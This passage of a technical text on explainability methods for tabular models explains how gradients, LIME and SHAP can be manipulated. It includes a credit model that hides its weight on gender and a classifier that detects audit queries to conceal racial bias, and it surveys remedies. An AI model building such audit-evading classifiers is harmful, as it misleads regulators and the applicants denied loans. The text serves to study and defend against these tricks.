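| $x_2$ | 1 | 4 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $3x_1 - 2x_2$ | 1 | 4 | (3, −2) | (0.5, 0.5) |

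Testing on real rows cannot distinguish these models, however many rows are used. Yet the gradient attributes the output entirely to the first column in one model and entirely to the second in another, and in the last model it makes the second column appear to count against the applicant.

All the rows lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. Along this line, raising both columns by 1 raises the output by 1, so the two gradient entries must sum to 1. The data don't determine the individual entries, because those depend on outputs away from the line.

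When two columns are identical, training doesn't determine how the attribution is divided between them. If a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is trained by gradient descent, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random initial value. If the weights start at (0.4, −0.3) and training brings their sum to 1, they end at (0.85, 0.15). A different random start gives different attributions, which is one reason why rankings of correlated columns can change on retraining. A penalty on large weights would pull both towards 0.5, but the data don't favour an equal split.

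Integrated Gradients has the same problem. Its path from the baseline (0, 0) to the row (1, 1) runs along the diagonal, where the two columns are equal. For the model $3x_1 - 2x_2$, the attributions are still (3, −2), because the method uses the full gradient at each point, including the component perpendicular to the diagonal.

The last column of the table removes that part. Projecting a gradient onto the diagonal means multiplying it by

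$$P = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

which replaces each entry with the average of the two. All three models then get the same explanation.

### The general result

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They treat each row as a point in $D$-dimensional space, with one dimension per column, and assume that the real rows lie on a smooth surface with only $d$ dimensions, the *data manifold*. At each row, the gradient has a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. The theorem states that, subject to some smoothness conditions, one can alter a model to have any chosen perpendicular part without changing the model's outputs on the surface.

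The construction is short. Near a row, describe each point by its position $u$ along the surface and by $D - d$ numbers $t_k$ that measure how far it lies off the surface, so that every $t_k$ is zero for a real row. If $f(u)$ is the model's output on the surface and $v_k(u)$ are the desired slopes, set

$$F(u, t) = f(u) + \sum_k t_k\,v_k(u) .$$

The added terms are zero on the surface, so the outputs there don't change, but the slope in the direction of $t_k$ is now $v_k$. The rest of the proof joins these local pieces into one smooth function. The model $3x_1 - 2x_2$ has the same form, since it equals $x_1 + 2(x_1 - x_2)$ and the added term is zero when the columns are equal.

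Anders and colleagues also bounded how closely a manipulated explanation can match an arbitrary target. With all entries scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the $d$ of $D$ entries that the data determine can each miss their target by at most 1, and the others can match exactly, so the mean squared error is at most $d/D$. For an image with 1,024 pixels that varies in 10 directions, the bound is about 0.01. For a table with 20 columns that varies in 15 directions, it is 0.75, which is weak because the error cannot exceed 1 anyway. Nearly complete control over the explanation is thus mainly a danger for images. In a table, a single dependency still allows someone to rearrange the attributions of the columns involved, which may be enough for their purpose.

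For deep networks there is no formula for the manipulated model, so Anders and colleagues trained a copy of the network to match both the original's outputs and a target explanation in the shape of the number 42. They did this with convolutional networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points on the digits and clothing and by at most 0.94 on the photographs. On test images not used in training, the explanations closely resembled the 42.

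The perpendicular part of the gradient can matter even without any manipulation. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured what fraction of a gradient's length lies along the data surface for ordinary image networks. The fraction was larger than for a random vector on all six data sets, but smaller than for Integrated Gradients or the gradient times the input. They also showed that a network can predict new images well without its gradients lining up with the data. These measurements do not transfer directly to tables, because the expected fraction for a random vector is roughly $\sqrt{d/D}$ when the data surface has $d$ dimensions and the input has $D$. That is 0.1 for their digits but 0.87 for the 20-column table.

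### A credit model that discriminates

The tabular example in Anders and colleagues' paper is a logistic regression, not a network. They had tried two real credit data sets, but the licences did not allow them to publish the results, so they generated artificial applicants. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income lies between 0 and 1. The bank's score is

$$0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}},$$

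and a higher score makes a loan more likely. The gradient of the score is (0.9, 0.1), so anyone who looks at it can see the discrimination.

The bank then adds a column for taxes, which are always 40% of income. Since $0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights for gender, income and taxes become (0.9, 400.1, −1000). When the explanation is scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1, as Anders and colleagues do, gender's share falls from 90% to 0.06%, and the decision appears to rest on the applicant's finances.

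The weight on gender is still 0.9, but the bank has made it small relative to the weights on income and taxes. A careful reader could notice this from the unscaled numbers. For a man with income 0.5, the gradient times the input is 0.9 for gender, 200.05 for income and −200 for taxes. The income and tax values add up to 0.05, which is what income contributed before.

If the file also contained a column that copies gender, such as the applicant's form of address coded in the same way, the bank could use a less conspicuous trick and move the whole weight of 0.9 to that column. The gradient for gender would then be zero, none of the other numbers would look odd, and women would be refused as often as before. Slack and colleagues' method of hiding bias from LIME and SHAP also relies on the freedom to change how a model behaves on inputs unlike the real data, but it manipulates the model's outputs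 there instead of its gradient.

### Projecting onto the directions in which the data vary

Anders and colleagues propose the same remedy as in the equal-columns example. They project the gradient onto the data surface at the row and discard the perpendicular part. Two models that agree on the surface have the same slopes along it, so their projected gradients are identical.

In the credit example, all applicants lie on a plane perpendicular to $\hat w = (0, 0.4, -1)$. To project a gradient $w$, one subtracts its component in that direction:

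$$Pw = w - \frac{w\cdot\hat w}{\hat w\cdot\hat w}\,\hat w .$$

This gives approximately (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both the unmanipulated weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the manipulated ones. Gender again has by far the largest entry.

With real data one usually has to estimate the surface. Anders and colleagues use two methods for this:

- Find the row's nearest neighbours in the training data and fit a flat $d$-dimensional plane through them.
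- Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input to a few numbers and reconstructs it. The directions in which the reconstruction moves most when those numbers change approximate the directions along the surface.

Fitting 30-dimensional planes worked for the digits and clothing. The colour photographs were too far apart for neighbours to be useful, so Anders and colleagues used autoencoders instead, and the computation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected explanations of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike. When the researchers trained networks specifically to distort the projected explanations, they had considerably less success. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for the autoencoder method outside an idealised limit.

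Shapley values have a counterpart to this projection. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compares two logistic regressions with weights (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1) on artificial data whose first two columns are identical. The two models' Shapley values are nearly the same when the removed columns take values compatible with the known ones (the conditional version), but can differ greatly with marginal or fixed replacement values. The conditional version's advantage shrinks as the first two columns become less correlated.

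Projection raises difficulties for tables that are mostly absent for images, one of which is that perpendicularity depends on units. If the second department in the equal-columns example records salaries in a unit one tenth the size, then $x_2 = 10x_1$, and the gradient (1, 0) of the model $x_1$ projects to (1/101, 10/101). When the salary rises by one of the first department's units, the columns rise by 1 and 10 and contribute 1/101 and 100/101 to the change in output. The second column now gets 99% of the credit instead of half, although the model doesn't use it and only the unit has changed. Standardising the columns gives a reproducible answer, but it is still a convention that the user has to choose and report.

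Most dependencies in real tables are also approximate. If two columns differ slightly, the analyst must decide whether to treat the differences as noise around the surface or as a separate direction, and this choice can change the projected gradient considerably.

### Columns that contain only 0 or 1

One-hot encoding creates an exact dependency between columns. If housing status has the values "owns", "rents" and "lives free", the three new columns always add up to 1. Adding 5 to the weights of all three columns and subtracting 5 from the model's constant term therefore leaves the output for every real applicant unchanged. Weights of (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) become (5.2, 4.9, 4.9), and the explanation now gives large positive attributions to every kind of housing, including the two that had negative weights. Only the differences between the three weights matter. The projection in this case subtracts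 their average, which restores the original values.

For a nonlinear model even the differences between the slopes can mislead, because a one-hot column has no values between 0 and 1. Take a single such column and the model

$$f(x) = \min(1, 2x).$$

A very small network can compute $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2x)$, where $x$ is 1 if an applicant owns a home and 0 otherwise. The output is 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so this column alone determines the output. But the output reaches 1 at $x = 0.5$ and is flat after that, so the gradient at $x = 1$ is zero, and the saliency map for a homeowner would assign zero to home ownership. For an applicant who does not own a home, the gradient is 2, twice the change that switching the column would cause.

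On a column that takes only the values 0 and 1, the functions $x^2$ and $\min(1, 2x)$ have the same outputs, so the training data cannot favour either. Yet the gradients at 0 and 1 are 0 and 2 for $x^2$, and 2 and 0 for $\min(1, 2x)$. Sundararajan and colleagues used a similar example, a flat network, to motivate Integrated Gradients, but its input could change by a small amount. Here the data has only two points, so there is no direction along it onto which to project the gradient.

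Integrated Gradients gives 1 for both functions if the baseline is 0, because the attributions must add up to the change in output. When a category is encoded as several one-hot columns, this requirement fixes only the total of their attributions. For example, the model $x_{\text{owns}} + 10\,(x_{\text{owns}} + x_{\text{rents}} - 1)$ could be applied to people who either own or rent. With a renter as the baseline, an owner gets attributions of 11 for owning and −10 for not renting. These add up to 1, the real difference in output between an owner and a renter. It is therefore safer to explain a categorical column by switching the whole category, running the model again and reporting the change in output. This also requires some care, because the new category may conflict with the rest of the row.

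### Adding the same function to every class score

The freedom described so far comes from dependencies in the data. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found another that comes from the usual last step of a classifier. Many networks compute one score $f_i(x)$ per class and convert the scores to probabilities with the *softmax*,

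$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

Adding any function $g(x)$ to every score multiplies the softmax numerator and each term of the denominator by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. But the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla g(x)$, which can be any vector at a given input.

Suppose a lender's network has the score $x_{\text{income}}$ for "repays" and $x_{\text{debt}}$ for "defaults". Adding $5x_{\text{age}}$ to both scores leaves every probability unchanged, but changes the gradient of the "defaults" score with respect to income, debt and age from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 5). Age then appears to be the main reason for expecting a default, although it has no effect on the prediction. Unlike the manipulated tax model, this network gives the same probabilities as the original even on impossible rows, so no test of those probabilities could distinguish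 the two networks.

This matters in practice because, as Anders and colleagues note, explanation software conventionally uses the scores before the softmax. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered an image network in this way. Explanations based on the network's pre-softmax scores then highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image contained, while those based on its probabilities stayed the same.

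The added function cancels in the gradient of a probability or of the difference between two scores. In the lender's case, the difference between the "defaults" and "repays" scores has gradient (−1, 1, 0) in both versions. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is this vector multiplied by $p(1-p)$, so the columns keep their ranking but the numbers become very small when the network is confident. A network with a single score and no softmax over classes does not have the problem of an added function.

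Gradients taken after the softmax can still be unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that one can add a tiny, high-frequency wave such as $\varepsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 while its gradient can change by 10. They advise practitioners to avoid gradients of class scores, or to use them only on networks trained with extra penalties that keep the gradients well behaved. Their experiments supporting those penalties used image networks.

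### Randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some saliency maps for images barely depend on the network. The paper objected that people judged these methods largely by how convincing the pictures looked, and it proposed two tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the explanations before and after. The second compares explanations from a network trained on the real labels with those from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. If an explanation hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

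They applied the tests to the Inception network and to smaller networks for digits and clothing. The plain gradient changed substantially, as it should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same picture even when all the weights were random. For Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of a bird was still visible because both methods multiply by the input. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

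Results vary on other kinds of data. For tables, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* applies the weight randomisation test to a fully connected network that predicts the quality of 4,898 white wines from 11 measurements. With all the weights randomised, Shapley values and similar attributions had a correlation near zero with the originals, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still had a correlation of about 0.5. The likely cause is multiplication by the input, because a measurement far from its baseline tends to get a large attribution whatever the weights are. In images, however, this multiplication preserved the sizes of the attributions but not their signs.

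Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) found in *Don't Get Me Wrong* that, on time series, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP all did well on the weight test, while Guided Backpropagation again did badly. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, a language model, on film reviews. Integrated Gradients changed almost completely when they randomised the weights, with or without the multiplication. They attribute this to how each word's score is computed, by adding up many positive and negative entries that largely cancel. We can therefore infer little about how a method will do on a table from its result on photographs.

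*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that a method can fail these tests for reasons other than ignoring the weights, such as the choice of task. Sarpong and Commey regard the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and the equal-columns example shows why. The gradient passes easily because it responds to changes in every weight, including changes that do not affect the output for any real row.

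### Asking what happens if one column alone changes

Calling any of the unprojected gradients wrong is open to a serious objection. The gradient of $3x_1 - 2x_2$ is (3, −2). Raising the second column by 1 while holding the first fixed lowers the output by 2, but the projected gradient (0.5, 0.5) would predict a rise. Projection also assigns importance to columns that the model ignores, such as taxes in the honest credit model.

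*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) defends a similar position for Shapley values. An applicant who wants to know why a model refused a loan is asking about the model, and in the loan example the marginal version was better at finding changes that alter the prediction. In the biological example, where the aim was to discover real relationships in the data, the conditional version found more of the true features when the model used few columns. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) draws the same distinction, but notes that the marginal version can depend on off-distribution inputs.

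The objection is strongest when the dependency between columns can break. A clerk may mistype one of the two salaries, or the government may change the tax rate. If taxes fall from 40% to 35% of income, the manipulated credit model adds 50.1 points per unit of income instead of 0.1. An applicant with income 0.5 then gains about 25 points, which guarantees approval for men and women alike. The honest model does not have this weakness. The unprojected gradient distinguishes the two models, so an auditor concerned about data errors or future changes should examine it.

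A single column's slope is much less useful for explaining a decision about a real applicant. Under a fixed tax rate, applicants can't raise their income without also raising their taxes, so the slope for income alone doesn't describe a change they could make. Single-column slopes are also poor evidence that a bank treats people fairly, since the bank can shift the model's weight from gender to form of address and still refuse the same women. For both purposes, slopes along the directions in which the data vary are better evidence, provided the report states how the columns were scaled and groups those that vary together.

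Someone with access to the model can compute the gradient with and without projection and compare the two. In the credit example, the projected part makes up 99.9% of the length of the unmanipulated model's gradient, but only 0.08% of the manipulated one's. A very low percentage means that the unprojected attributions mostly describe how the model responds to combinations of values that real applicants don't have. It does not prove manipulation, because random initialisation can also leave a large perpendicular part.

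## A biased classifier that LIME and SHAP report as harmless

The bank in the previous section changed its model's gradients without changing its decisions. LIME and KernelSHAP don't use gradients, but they run the model on altered rows, many of which are unlike any real applicant. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest company can exploit this. In their scenario, the company wants to use a discriminatory classifier for bail, parole or credit decisions. Regulators and customers can submit rows and see the outputs but not how the classifier works, and they may use LIME or SHAP to judge whether it is acceptable.

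### Two rules in one classifier

The company's classifier contains a biased rule $f$, which decides by race or sex, and a harmless rule $\psi$, which ignores both. A detector inside the classifier judges whether each incoming row looks like real data. The output is

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real row,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The classifier applies its biased rule to real people because their rows look like real data. LIME and KernelSHAP query it mostly with off-distribution rows, so they receive the harmless rule's outputs and describe that rule instead. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares this to the diesel scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

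LIME's weighted regression shows why the explanation comes out this way. Put the sampled rows into a matrix $Z$ and their weights into a diagonal matrix $W$. Least squares then gives the coefficients

$$\beta_e = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W\, e ,$$

where $e$ now stands for the list of outputs. The coefficients are linear in the outputs, so one can split them into the coefficients for the harmless rule and a remainder:

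$$\beta_e = \beta_\psi + (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W\,(e - \psi).$$

The difference $e - \psi$ is zero for every sample that the detector classifies as altered. If it classifies all of them as altered, the remainder is zero, and LIME's explanation of the discriminatory classifier is identical to its explanation of the harmless rule. Selecting a few columns doesn't change this, since that step also uses only the samples and their outputs.

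Showing users how well the surrogate fits the samples, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, doesn't reveal the bias here. The samples and outputs are the same as for the harmless rule, so the surrogate fits equally well.

The detector can easily recognize LIME's altered copies, because adding random noise to a column of 0s and 1s produces values such as 0.37, which no real row contains. When Slack and colleagues compressed the COMPAS data and LIME's copies to two dimensions, the copies were still visibly separate from the real defendants. A narrower kernel doesn't solve the problem, because it changes only the rows' weights. Slack and colleagues varied the kernel width from $0.15\sqrt{M}$ to $0.95\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of columns, and the classifier's bias stayed hidden equally well at every width.

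### The experiments

Slack and colleagues used COMPAS, German Credit and a third data set, Communities and Crime. The third data set describes 1,994 US communities by their population, economy and policing, and labels each by whether its violent crime rate is above the median. Its sensitive column is the percentage of white residents.

On each data set the biased rule used only the sensitive column. On COMPAS, for example, it labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The harmless rule used one or two decoy columns, which were artificial and unrelated to race for COMPAS and Communities and Crime. For German Credit the decoy was an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income. All results come from the 10% of rows the researchers held out.

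Without concealment, LIME and SHAP both ranked the sensitive column first. The table gives the results with concealment.

| Data set | LIME, one decoy: decoy ranked first | SHAP, one decoy: sensitive column not first | SHAP, two decoys: sensitive column not first |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested |

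For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the decoy's went from 0 to 0.42. Across the LIME experiments with one decoy, the sensitive column ranked second or third about as often as any irrelevant column. When there were two decoys, they held the top two ranks for nearly every row.

The paper's introduction claims that neither method flagged the sensitive column as important for any test case. This is too strong for SHAP, which ranked race first for 16% of COMPAS defendants with one decoy and for 33% with two. Even with one decoy, a regulator who checked the explanations for 20 randomly chosen defendants would have had about a 97% chance of seeing race ranked first at least once. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also argue that a few undisguised cases would be enough to raise suspicion. LIME never ranked race first for any COMPAS defendant.

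Other groups have reproduced the main finding. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, reran the COMPAS experiment with the published code and got nearly identical results. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, repeated the experiments on all three data sets and also found that the concealment worked.

The classifiers in these experiments combined two hand-written rules with a random forest detector, so the experiments don't show how easily a deep network could learn to behave like this. But the regression argument holds for any model.

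A milder version of the problem can arise without dishonesty. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) point out in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that a model can be perfectly accurate on real data and still have Shapley values very different from those of the true relationship. Other researchers have reported hiding a column's influence from gradient methods as well.

### Whether the decisions stay the same

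Hiding the bias helps the company only if real people still get the biased decision. Slack and colleagues measured how often the two-rule classifier agreed with the biased rule on held-out rows. The version designed against LIME agreed on every row in all three data sets. The version designed against SHAP agreed on 91% of rows in COMPAS, 75% in Communities and Crime and 80% in German Credit. So the claim that the classifier keeps its decisions while changing its explanations holds for LIME but only partly for SHAP.

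These percentages understate how often the harmless rule replaced the biased one. A random decoy gives the same answer as the biased rule about half the time, so 9% disagreement on COMPAS suggests that the harmless rule decided around 18% of cases. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja counted directly in their own COMPAS experiment and found that the biased rule decided 98% of cases in the LIME version and 80% in the SHAP version, which fits the estimate.

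By the same reasoning, 25% disagreement on Communities and Crime would mean that the harmless rule decided about half the cases. However, Carmichael and Scheirer got 97% to 99% agreement on that data set, so it is uncertain how often concealing the bias changes decisions there. Their figures for COMPAS (91% to 93%) and German Credit (83%) are close to the original ones.

On COMPAS, the biased rule labels all African-American defendants high-risk and no one else, so counting its decisions by race on real rows would expose the bias without any explanation method. A subtler bias would be harder to find this way, because groups can have different outcomes even if the model doesn't use the sensitive column.

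### Why SHAP was harder to mislead

SHAP's altered rows are more realistic than LIME's because they contain background values instead of random noise. Some of the most heavily weighted SHAP rows differ from the original in only one or two columns and can closely resemble real people's records. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, the detector's accuracy, averaged over real and altered rows, was 99% for LIME but only 71% to 85% for SHAP.

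Slack and colleagues also tested detectors of different quality on COMPAS. They measured quality by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed rows and false alarms. With a poor detector, both methods correctly ranked race first. LIME's explanations changed abruptly once the F1 score passed about 0.8. SHAP's changed gradually, starting at about 0.45, and only a very accurate detector hid race from SHAP completely. Chauhan and colleagues found the same pattern, with changes starting at about 0.75 for LIME and 0.5 for SHAP.

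SHAP's attributions, unlike LIME's, must also add up to the difference between the row's output and the background average. The row itself is real, so its output comes from the biased rule. With a perfect detector, every other output comes from the harmless rule, and the Shapley value of column $i$ is

$$\phi_i(e) = \phi_i(\psi) + \frac{f(x) - \psi(x)}{M} .$$

The second term appears because the output switches to the biased rule only when the last column takes its real value. Each column comes last in $1/M$ of the orders, so SHAP gives every column an equal share of whatever the harmless rule cannot account for. These equal shares don't single out race, but they can weaken the decoy.

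In an invented table with ten columns, half the background rows belong to African-American defendants, and half have a decoy value of 1. The defendant whose prediction is being explained is African-American and has a decoy value of 0, so the biased rule outputs 1 and the harmless rule outputs 0. The average output over the background is 0.5, so under the harmless rule alone, SHAP would give the decoy −0.5. The classifier applies the biased rule to this defendant, and SHAP splits the difference of 1 between the two rules equally among the ten columns. The decoy therefore gets −0.4, and each of the other columns, including race, gets 0.1.

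With two decoys, the harmless rule in the experiments gave 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Neither decoy determines the output alone, so they share the −0.5 and get −0.15 each after the same addition. Race, at 0.1, is now close behind. If the detector mistakes a random share of the mixed rows for real ones, race ranks first for this defendant when that share exceeds about 38% with one decoy, but only 9% with two. Real detectors don't make mistakes at random, so the exact percentages mean little, but they illustrate why a second decoy made the concealment less successful. Slack and colleagues similarly suggest that the condition on the sum tends to spread the attributions over several columns when no single column is the most informative.

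The choice of explanation method matters more than the method's settings. Changing the number of background rows for SHAP from 10 to 5 or 15 didn't expose the bias, and a background of all zeros hid it better. But classifiers designed to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, and those designed to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. So a regulator who uses both methods has a better chance of noticing a problem than one who uses only LIME.

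### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of LIME and SHAP in SHLIME, which multiplies LIME's coefficient for each column by that column's SHAP value. On COMPAS, SHLIME ranked race first in more than 80% of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75. Above that score, its performance declined more gradually than LIME's.

This is weak evidence of protection, because Chauhan and colleagues used detectors designed for LIME or for SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a detector designed for the combination. Multiplication also has drawbacks. If LIME gives race a coefficient of 0, as for the COMPAS defendant above, the product is 0 whatever the SHAP value is. Two negative attributions also multiply to a positive one, so the user can no longer tell from the sign whether a column raised or lowered the output.

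### Detecting the second rule

Carmichael and Scheirer look for the pattern that the two rules create, in which altered rows get different outputs from the real rows around them. The regulator first collects a set of realistic rows and obtains the classifier's outputs for them. For any further row, the method finds its nearest neighbours in this set. It then computes a typical distance $d_{\text{same}}$ to the neighbours with the same output as the row and $d_{\text{other}}$ to those with a different one. The row's score is

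$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}} .$$

If the neighbours with the same output are at distance 1 and the others at distance 3, the score is 0.75. If the classifier had given the row the opposite output, the score would be 0.25. The regulator computes these scores for real rows and for the explainer's altered rows, then compares the areas under the two cumulative distribution curves. A large positive difference means that the altered rows have unusually low scores, which suggests a second rule.

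For SHAP, the differences were between −0.05 and 0.00 without concealment and between 0.12 and 0.25 with it, so any cutoff between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the two groups. For LIME, they were between 0.07 and 0.11 without concealment and between 0.12 and 0.30 with it. Carmichael and Scheirer report that they detected every concealed classifier without false alarms, but for LIME this requires a cutoff between 0.11 and 0.12.

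They worked out these ranges from the same few classifiers on which they report success. For each method, three classifiers had no concealment and five did. Those without concealment were simple rules that use one column. A deep network can behave erratically on off-distribution rows even if nobody designed it to deceive, and it might then get a high difference too. The false-alarm rate for ordinary networks is therefore unknown, especially with LIME.

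The same scores can repair an explanation. The method discards altered rows with low scores, draws replacements, and runs LIME or SHAP on the remaining rows. Carmichael and Scheirer compared the repaired explanations with explanations of the same biased rule when it was not concealed. The mean squared difference was 0.02 or less in nine of ten experiments and 0.05 in the other. The repair needs little data, since the scores were almost as accurate with a tenth of the COMPAS rows.

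A regulator may still find it hard to collect realistic rows or pay for the many queries. The company might also notice the queries and become suspicious. Carmichael and Scheirer didn't test a company that uses the concealment only some of the time.

### Explaining with realistic rows

A more direct remedy is to stop sending the model unrealistic rows. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the sampling in LIME and SHAP with generators that learn the relationships between columns from the training data. The most successful generator was based on a random forest. They also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by mixing the row being explained with real rows from the data and averaging the changes in output. It is slower than KernelSHAP.

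They also considered a company that expects the new sampling and designs its detector accordingly. The table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive column first when there was one decoy. Higher percentages mean the concealment failed more often.

| Method and data set | Original sampling | Realistic sampling, company unprepared | Realistic sampling, company prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 100% |
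| LIME, German Credit | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SHAP, COMPAS | 43% | 93% | 20% |
| SHAP, German Credit | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 18% | 24% | 0% |
| IME, COMPAS | 77% | 77% | 75% |
| IME, German Credit | 67% | 60% | 64% |
| IME, Communities and Crime | 8% | 0% | 0% |

LIME improves greatly on COMPAS and German Credit, even when the company is prepared. SHAP improves much less, probably because it still mixes columns from two rows, and the mixture may be unrealistic even when both rows are realistic. With LIME, the generator produces whole rows.

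Nothing worked well on Communities and Crime, which has 100 columns, many of them shares of the same population that must add up to 1. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think their generators failed to reproduce such strict dependencies, while the company's detector detected them. This is discouraging for wide tables, where such dependencies are common.

The fall from 43% to 20% for SHAP on COMPAS is less serious than it looks, because better sampling can reduce the discrimination even where it fails to reveal it. A detector that has to recognise realistic altered rows also mistakes more real people for altered rows, and the classifier then gives those people the harmless decision. The biased rule decided only 43% of cases in this version of the classifier, compared with 80% under the original sampling. With LIME, a company that applied the biased rule only when its detector was at least 70% sure that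 a row was real could use it for just 14% of defendants.

Realistic sampling also changes the explanations of models that weren't built to fool LIME and SHAP. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compared explanations made with the original and the realistic sampling for several ordinary classifiers, including a neural network. For the network on COMPAS, the random-forest generator changed LIME's attributions by 0.097 per column on average and SHAP's by 0.016. They describe LIME's changes as considerable. We can't tell from this comparison which explanation is more faithful.

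One can also leave unrealistic rows out of the calculation instead of generating better ones. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) multiply the model's output for each mixed row by the row's probability density $p$, so that rare combinations hardly count. Taufiq and colleagues object that the attributions then describe the product $f \cdot p$ and not the model. In their example, two independent columns each follow a standard normal distribution and the model is $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels the $x_1$ term and leaves a function of $x_2$ alone. The method therefore gives zero attribution to $x_1$, the only column the model uses.

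Taufiq and colleagues' own method, ManifoldShap, averages the model's output over only those mixed rows that fall in a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of realistic data. If the known columns keep their values $x_S$ and the others take random background values $X_{\bar S}$, then

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr].$$

A 22-year-old with 25 years of service would fall outside the region $\mathcal{Z}$ and no longer affect the result. Changing the model outside $\mathcal{Z}$ has no effect on the attributions. Taufiq and colleagues also report that the method is less sensitive to correlations than conditional Shapley values are.

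That advantage disappears when the dependency is very strong. If one column is an exact copy of another, only rows in which the two agree are realistic, and ManifoldShap splits the credit equally between them even if the model ignores one, just as the conditional version does.

ManifoldShap also requires the user to decide which rows are realistic, usually by training another classifier. If this classifier accepts a row that the company's detector rejects, the harmless rule's output is still used to compute the explanation.

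## Counterfactual explanations that rest on no training data

LIME and SHAP compute their attributions from altered rows that the user never sees. A counterfactual explanation is itself an altered row shown to the user, so it matters whether training data supports the model's decision on that row.

A trained classifier divides the space of possible rows into regions and assigns a class to each. Some regions are small pockets that contain no training case of their class. They arise from where the model's trees or curves happened to place the boundaries between classes. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) showed that such pockets are common near the rows people might want explained, and that counterfactual methods sometimes return a row from inside one. These methods usually use only the model's outputs, so they cannot distinguish a pocket from a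 region that the training data support.

### A path back to a training case

Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual *justified* if a path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing a decision boundary. For a classifier $f$, a counterfactual $e$ and a training case $a$, there must be a continuous path $h$ with

$$h(0) = a, \qquad h(1) = e, \qquad f(h(t)) = f(e) \ \text{ for all } t \in [0,1].$$

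The path need not be straight. The rationale for the definition is that a user who trusts the model's decision on $a$ can extend that trust along the path, because the decision never changes there.

A hypothetical lender's model shows how a counterfactual can fail this condition. The model takes a majority vote of three small decision trees, which use the loan requested and the applicant's existing debt, both in thousands. The first tree approves loans from 4 to 5, the second approves debts from 4 to 5, and the third approves anyone whose loan or debt is below 2. The training data contain two approved applicants, one with a loan of 1 and a debt of 4.5, the other with a loan of 4.5 and a debt of 1. Each gets two votes, so the model classifies both correctly.

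The first two trees also outvote the third when the loan and the debt are both between 4 and 5, so the model approves applicants in this square. Nobody in the training data falls there, and the model refuses everyone just outside it. An applicant who wants 4.5 and owes 5.5 is refused, and the nearest counterfactual is a debt of 5, on the edge of the square. If the applicant pays off more and owes only 3, the model refuses again, and it doesn't approve until the debt is below 2.

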